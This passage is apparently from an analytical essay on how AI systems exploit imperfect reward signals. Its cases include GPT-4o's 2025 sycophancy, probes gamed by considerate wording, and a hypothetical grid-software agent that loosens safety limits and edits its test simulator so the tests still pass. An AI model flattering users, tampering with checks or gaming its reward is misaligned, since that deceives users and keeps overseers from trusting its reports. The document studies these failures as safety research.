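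Generators trained against such scorers have the same problem. DanceFlux is a version of the generator FLUX trained to score high on HPSv2.1 and to match the prompt closely, as measured by CLIP. For about 64% of the rewritten captions, its image fitted the request no better than its image for the original caption did. This is the reverse of the usual exploit, because the images look good but don't give users the bleakness they asked for.

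### The GPT-4o update

A label error can be hard to notice, as a case from a deployed system shows. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot became noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

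OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and the GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

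A mixture of two reward signals can go wrong even if neither signal gets worse. For example, suppose the total reward is the primary score plus w times the feedback score, and a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal but 2 points higher on feedback. The honest answer gets the higher total reward when w is below 0.5, but raising w above 0.5 makes training favour flattery.

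The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were people's judgements of real answers, so the feedback signal's part in the sycophancy looks more like label error than a failure on unfamiliar inputs. People liked being agreed with at the time, and the ratings recorded that correctly. This also explains why OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but they judged it in much the same way as the people whose ratings had helped train it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the metrics were good. None of its tests before release measured sycophancy specifically.

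OpenAI hasn't disclosed how large the reward models were, how it weighted the different signals, or whether it trained a separate reward model on the thumbs data. We therefore can't tell from this episode whether a larger reward model would have made the update more or less sycophantic.

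## Probes, fine-tuned reward models and an AI system's own values

People who draw lessons about AI values from an aesthetic predictor may be comparing it to a linear probe that estimates a value from a large model's activations, a reward model fine-tuned throughout on human judgements, or the values that guide an AI system's own choices. The predictor is built like a probe, though people use it as they would a reward model. It has much less in common with the values that guide an AI system's choices.

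### A moral probe built like an aesthetic predictor

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for moral acceptability. She collects short descriptions of actions, asks people to rate them, runs the descriptions through a large language model and records the activations at one layer. She then fits a linear regression from activations to ratings, which gives a list of weights w and a constant, as in LAION's head. The backbone again stays frozen.

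The moral probe has two advantages over the aesthetic predictor. A large language model has learned from text in which people argue about right and wrong, so it probably has more of the relevant features than CLIP has for beauty. The description of an action can also include its circumstances, whereas the aesthetic predictor doesn't receive the prompt. But the probe can only reweight features that the backbone already has.

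How much a probe's errors matter depends on what the probe is used for. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) discusses this for helper models, networks that help developers train or oversee a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if it is trained on the helper's output or if it understands its own situation. The risk is lower if the main system's training goal has little to do with the helper's output, as with a tool that only inspects the system's internals. The risk also depends on how capable the main system is and how much computing power is available for developing an exploit.

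LAION's predictor was first used to filter web images, which nobody had made to score well on it, and later as a training target. A moral probe that flags outputs for human review is used like the filter, so the results from DRaFT and similar methods have little bearing on it. Those results become relevant if the same probe supplies the reward in reinforcement learning.

If developers train a language model to raise the score of a probe on its own activations, training changes the backbone as well as the output. The model could then raise its score by representing a cruel action differently, without acting any better. An aesthetic predictor would understate this risk, because in the aesthetic experiments DRaFT could change the image generator but not CLIP.

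### Two features that come apart

A probe can predict people's judgements well while relying partly on something that has no influence on them. In this made-up example, each description of an action has two features:

- x₁, how much the action benefits the people it affects
- x₂, how considerate the wording is

People judge only the benefit, so the true value is v = x₁. Both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation in the training data is 0.9, because people usually describe kind acts in kind words. The backbone represents the wording exactly but the benefit imperfectly, as z = x₁ + error, where the error is independent and has a variance of 0.19. With unlimited training data, linear regression gives

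score = 0.50z + 0.45x₂.

On new descriptions of the same kind, this score correlates at 0.95 with people's judgements. A probe that used z alone would reach only 0.92, so using the wording improves the prediction. But if someone rewrote a description in more considerate language without changing the act, the score would go up even though people's judgement would stay the same.

Now suppose a language model writes proposals and training raises their scores. While benefit and wording can improve together, the proposals really do get better. The trouble starts when they compete, for instance because the most pleasant-sounding proposals leave out unpleasant but necessary steps. If one more unit of x₂ costs half a unit of x₁, the score changes on average by

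0.45 − 0.50 × 0.5 = +0.20,

while the true value falls by 0.5. The search keeps giving up benefit for wording as long as a unit of wording costs less than 0.9 units of benefit. A proposal with x₁ = −2 and x₂ = 5 scores 1.25 on average, which beats the 0.95 of a decent proposal with both features at 1. The training data would practically never include the bad proposal. If the features are normally distributed, descriptions with such considerate wording have an average benefit of 4.5, and −2 is about 15 standard deviations below that.

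More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, because 0.50 and 0.45 are already the weights for unlimited data. What matters is the ratio between them. If n is the variance of the backbone's error and ρ is the correlation between the features in training,

weight on x₂ / weight on z = nρ / (1 − ρ²).

A backbone with a tenth of the error variance lowers this ratio from 0.9 to 0.09, but raises the correlation with people's judgements only from 0.95 to 0.99. A modest gain on an ordinary test can therefore accompany a large gain in robustness. Developers can also keep the backbone and add training examples that describe cruel acts in considerate terms. If that lowers ρ to 0.5, the ratio falls to about 0.13. The 1,000 or so attacks that Bukharin and colleagues added to their training data probably helped in a similar way.

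Whether the probe's direction affects the language model's own behaviour is a separate question from what causes people's judgement. A model might represent how acceptable an action is without that information affecting whether it helps with the action. Researchers can test this by adding a multiple of w to the activations and checking whether the model's answers change. The probe's accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model uses the information, because a regression can find a direction that carries it even if later layers don't use it.

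### Frozen embeddings and fine-tuned reward models

Fine-tuning lets human judgements change the features themselves, which in the example means reducing n. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps with language. Its small scorers took frozen embeddings of 2,048 numbers from the language model Gemma 2B. Some scorers were neural networks with fewer than 0.6 million parameters, and others used LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. The paper compared them with reward models made by fine-tuning the language model itself, including one built on Gemma 2B with LoRA.

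The data were two sets of paired chatbot answers, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A gold reward model labelled the better answer in each pair. Sun and colleagues varied the number of pairs from 500 to 10,000 and the share of wrong labels from about 5% to about 45%.

The heads beat reward models built on GPT-2, a much older language model, in every condition. They matched or beat the adapted Gemma model when labels were scarce or very noisy, and they kept up with it on harmlessness throughout. They fell behind on helpfulness because the adapted model gained more from additional and cleaner labels.

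The frozen features' good results with poor labels are unsurprising. If wrong labels are spread evenly over the pairs, a comparison with a 45% error rate carries at most 0.007 bits of information, compared with 0.7 bits at an error rate of 5%. Ten thousand of the noisy comparisons then carry about as much information as 100 of the cleaner ones, which is little data for adapting a language model. This is only a rough guide, because close pairs had more wrong labels than others in the actual experiment. At the other extreme, with AVA's plentiful image ratings, Hentschel and colleagues got slightly better results from fine-tuning CLIP than from a linear probe.

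The comparison has several gaps as a test of the argument about optimization. The heads were nonlinear, so they were more flexible than LAION's. LoRA adapts a model less thoroughly than full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues' sample code tests each scorer by having it pick the best of 500 answers, a KL divergence of about 5.2 nats, and they ran no reinforcement learning. In the two-feature example, selection this mild would mostly favour proposals with both high benefit and good wording. A frozen head and a fine-tuned model could therefore look equally good at best-of-500 and still differ greatly under stronger optimization. Finding out whether they do would require training the same language model against each for long enough to see the gold reward fall.

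Small heads also reduce the compute needed to search through many candidate answers. A best-of-500 test on 2,000 prompts needs a million scores. Sun and colleagues report that a head usually produces these in under a minute once the embeddings exist, while six million scores from a reward model with 2 billion parameters can take more than 100 hours on an older GPU. A language model also produces embeddings as it writes the answers, so a developer could score far more candidates for the same money. If the scorer is flawed, the larger search would do harm as well as good.

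Sun and colleagues, who trained 12,000 models in under a day without GPUs, also averaged the scores of ten heads. Averaging helped, but it helped less when only about 5% of the labels were wrong. That fits the earlier arithmetic on ensembles, since cleaner labels lead to fewer errors specific to individual heads, which are the errors that averaging reduces.

An aesthetic predictor can therefore reasonably stand in for a fine-tuned reward model as a fixed target, but it understates how well such a model resists optimization. It is unclear by how much, since fine-tuning brought only modest gains in these tests, and Bukharin and colleagues found serious errors even in a fine-tuned model with 340 billion parameters.

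### Caring about diamonds and caring about scores

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks much of the worry about exploitable scorers comes from a mistaken picture of how an AI system would be motivated. In that picture, a grader scores plans and the system looks for the plan with the highest score, so developers need a grader that no plan can fool. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner calls such robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". A system that cares only about how many diamonds a very smart person *thinks* a plan will produce doesn't care about diamonds themselves.

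His main illustration is a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him want to do whatever she would rate as hard work, or make him want to work hard. At first, the two versions of the boy behave alike. Then the boy who wants good ratings notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans slightly higher if they involve spending time near him. As the boy gets cleverer, he finds bigger flaws in her judgement, until he finds a meaningless blackboard scribble that she would rate at ten million. The boy who wants to work hard could find the same scribble, but it wouldn't appeal to him because writing it isn't hard work.

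This boy still evaluates his plans, but Turner argues that he uses the evaluation to choose between them and doesn't have a high evaluation as his goal. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is doing the same. He might be wrong about which is the most fun, but he isn't looking for a plan that he would overrate. A system that wants diamonds and can reflect on its own thinking can also predict that hunting for flaws in its own idea of a diamond would waste time and lead to fewer diamonds, so it has a reason to think about something else.

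Turner limits the argument to how a trained system makes decisions and excludes the scores that developers use to train it. The image generator in DRaFT doesn't evaluate plans or aim at a high score. Gradient descent, which has no values that could make it avoid an exploit, raises the score by changing the generator's weights. So even if Turner is right about values, a developer who trains a system against a flawed reward model still has the problem that the aesthetic experiments demonstrate.

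He also argues that a person's love of candy is a collection of habits and influences on decisions, such as reaching for candy when hungry. Removing one of these habits wouldn't stop the person from loving candy. But no part of the brain computes a number that one could safely maximize. An input that excited the candy-related neurons as much as possible would probably be bizarre and need not involve candy.

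The same would apply to a probe for an AI system's own values. If researchers optimized another model against such a probe and got nonsense, that would be evidence that the probe is a poor reward model. It wouldn't show that the original system had bad values, because the system doesn't have to maximize the probe's output in normal operation.

### Planning as a search for errors

In an online discussion, someone asked why the safety properties of a powerful AI system should have to withstand an adversary. A public chatbot needs this robustness because some of its users attack it. But the person argued that if a system is trying to break its own safety properties, its designers have already made a serious mistake.

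One reply was that the system's own planner is the adversary. A system might have a world model that predicts the results of actions and a value network that rates those results. Its planner searches many possible futures for the one with the highest rating. If the value network badly overrates some strange future, the planner will tend to find it, even though no part of the system is built to cause harm.

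A defender of Turner's view answered that a capable system also chooses what to think about. Suppose a system wants diamonds but would also count a certain fake as a diamond. During training, thinking about geology and manufacturing led to diamonds, so those habits of thought grew stronger, while looking for loopholes in the concept of a diamond was never rewarded. The other side replied that it might have been rewarded briefly. Each time an odd trick got too high a score from the value network, the trainers would correct the network, but the habit of trying odd tricks could survive. In a new environment, the network would have new flaws that such tricks could exploit. The defender expected more useful habits to displace this one, but neither side had experimental evidence.

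Suppose one plan in 10,000 is a disaster that the system rates above every good plan. A system that considers five random plans has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including such a plan. With 10,000 plans, the chance is 63%. If reflection removes 99% of these disasters before the system evaluates them, the chance with 10,000 plans falls to 1%, but with a million plans it returns to 63%. So Turner's kind of caution can help a lot, but the number of plans still matters. A system that deliberately searched for high ratings would do worse, because its search would favour the disasters rather than include them only by chance.

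The arithmetic assumes that some disastrous plans get very high ratings. If the rating errors were only independent, normally distributed noise, as in the earlier example of selection, choosing from more plans would still improve the expected result. Planning over many options does favour overrated plans, but it ends badly only if some of the overestimates are large enough, which is premise 2 applied to a system's own evaluations.

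An ordinary search for efficiency will also keep producing borderline cases of a system's concepts, even if the system isn't trying to fool itself. One of Turner's critics imagined a diamond-making system that finds a cheaper process which leaves some impurities. Even a tiny saving is worth having across a vast number of factories, so the system has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond.

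The critics also objected that a reflective system can avoid only the plans it would count as mistakes by its own standard. If trainers rewarded it for making pretty, transparent rocks that they mistook for diamonds, it might later fill the world with clear quartz. This would be an excellent idea by its own standard, so reflection would not reveal an error. In the notation used earlier, Turner's argument is about whether the system fools its own score s, but people care about the difference between s and the true value v.

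Turner accepts that values can come out wrong in training, but thinks they need much less precision than a grader does. One person may prefer pink diamonds and another white ones, but both would make diamonds if they could. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand a system as intelligent as the ones it would have to grade. A critic replied that a grader only has to be good enough that the particular system it grades can't exploit its mistakes, and that it could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself. The critic also thought that developers would need much the same tools to instil good values, since they have to notice when they are rewarding pictures of diamonds rather than real ones.

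Experiments with scorers provide only indirect evidence on this. The mouse with cat fur shows that a network can learn a useful concept from examples and still misapply it to something unusual, which supports the worry about quartz. It doesn't show that a system with that concept would search for such cases itself, because DRaFT performed the search in that experiment.

### When an imperfect objective ends in catastrophe

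A bad image wastes a little computing power, so aesthetic predictors can't show how an imperfect objective leads to disaster. Marklund and colleagues prove that it does under certain conditions. Their agent knows its environment and picks the course of action with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward is consequentialist, meaning it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

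Marklund and colleagues count a result as catastrophic if it is worse than a safety threshold V†, which lies somewhere between two baselines. The first, V₀, is the best average result from acting without any information about the environment or what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second, V̄, is the best average result from competently maximizing a reward function that contains no information about what people want. A superintelligent robot doing this would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

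Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a code change accepted. Suppose instead that it is very competent and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the limits that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so the tests still pass. The operators could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but they couldn't list every possible trick in advance.

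The first theorem gives the minimum amount of information that the proxy must contain about the true reward for the agent to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) · D.

For each outcome, there is some chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability V† and one with probability V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the results behind V̄. The factor 1/p arises because many good outcomes turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to identify enough good outcomes to include one that the agent can reach.

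With V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is over 150 times what the 15 million comparisons in *WorldPM* could supply at one bit each, but far less than the text that language models learn from. Marklund and colleagues estimate millions or billions of terabytes for the coding agent, because they treat an outcome as a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. Specifying a single good record might take terabytes, so in their simplified calculation safe outcomes are an extremely small fraction of all possible ones.

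This resembles Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts and has a similar weakness. Like the selection model of Aouad and colleagues, the theorem assumes that rewards are independent, so knowing that one blackout is bad provides no information about a nearly identical one.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their second theorem allows some generalization. It groups outcomes so that rewards are identical within a group and independent between groups, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that this chance may be no higher than for a single outcome, because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. But that assumes the extreme case where either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. If a group had 1,000 outcomes, each attainable with an independent chance of 1 in 1,000, the agent could reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the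 factor 1/p would fall from 1,000 to about 1.6. Real cases presumably fall between these two extremes, and a good backbone matters because it can make the groups larger.

In the third theorem, Marklund and colleagues limit the agent by keeping it close to the best uninformed behaviour, using the earlier formula for combining a generative prior with a score. The uninformed behaviour is the prior, the expected proxy reward is the score, and λ = 1/β sets how hard the agent optimizes. They prove that, however little information about people's preferences a proxy is allowed to contain, there is some proxy and some λ for which the agent does better than V₀. The only condition is that the best uninformed courses of action sometimes differ in how good they really are. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, guarantees that a useful setting exists, but a developer still has to find it, much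 as Clark and colleagues had to compare images to decide how far to scale back their trained weights.

The catastrophe results cover an agent that maximizes a proxy fixed in advance. They don't cover an agent that keeps learning what people want, or one that people judge by its actions, as when it learns to imitate them. They also don't cover a system trained with reinforcement learning if developers stop the training early and deploy it with frozen weights, because it needn't be maximizing anything when it acts. Marklund and colleagues leave that case to future work, but note that some people worry such systems might behave as if they were maximizing an objective. Turner argues that a system could pursue diamonds competently without maximizing an objective, in which case the theorems wouldn't apply to it. His critics argue that capable planning amounts to maximizing the system's own evaluation.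 If they are right, the theorems would be relevant, provided the independence assumption roughly holds.
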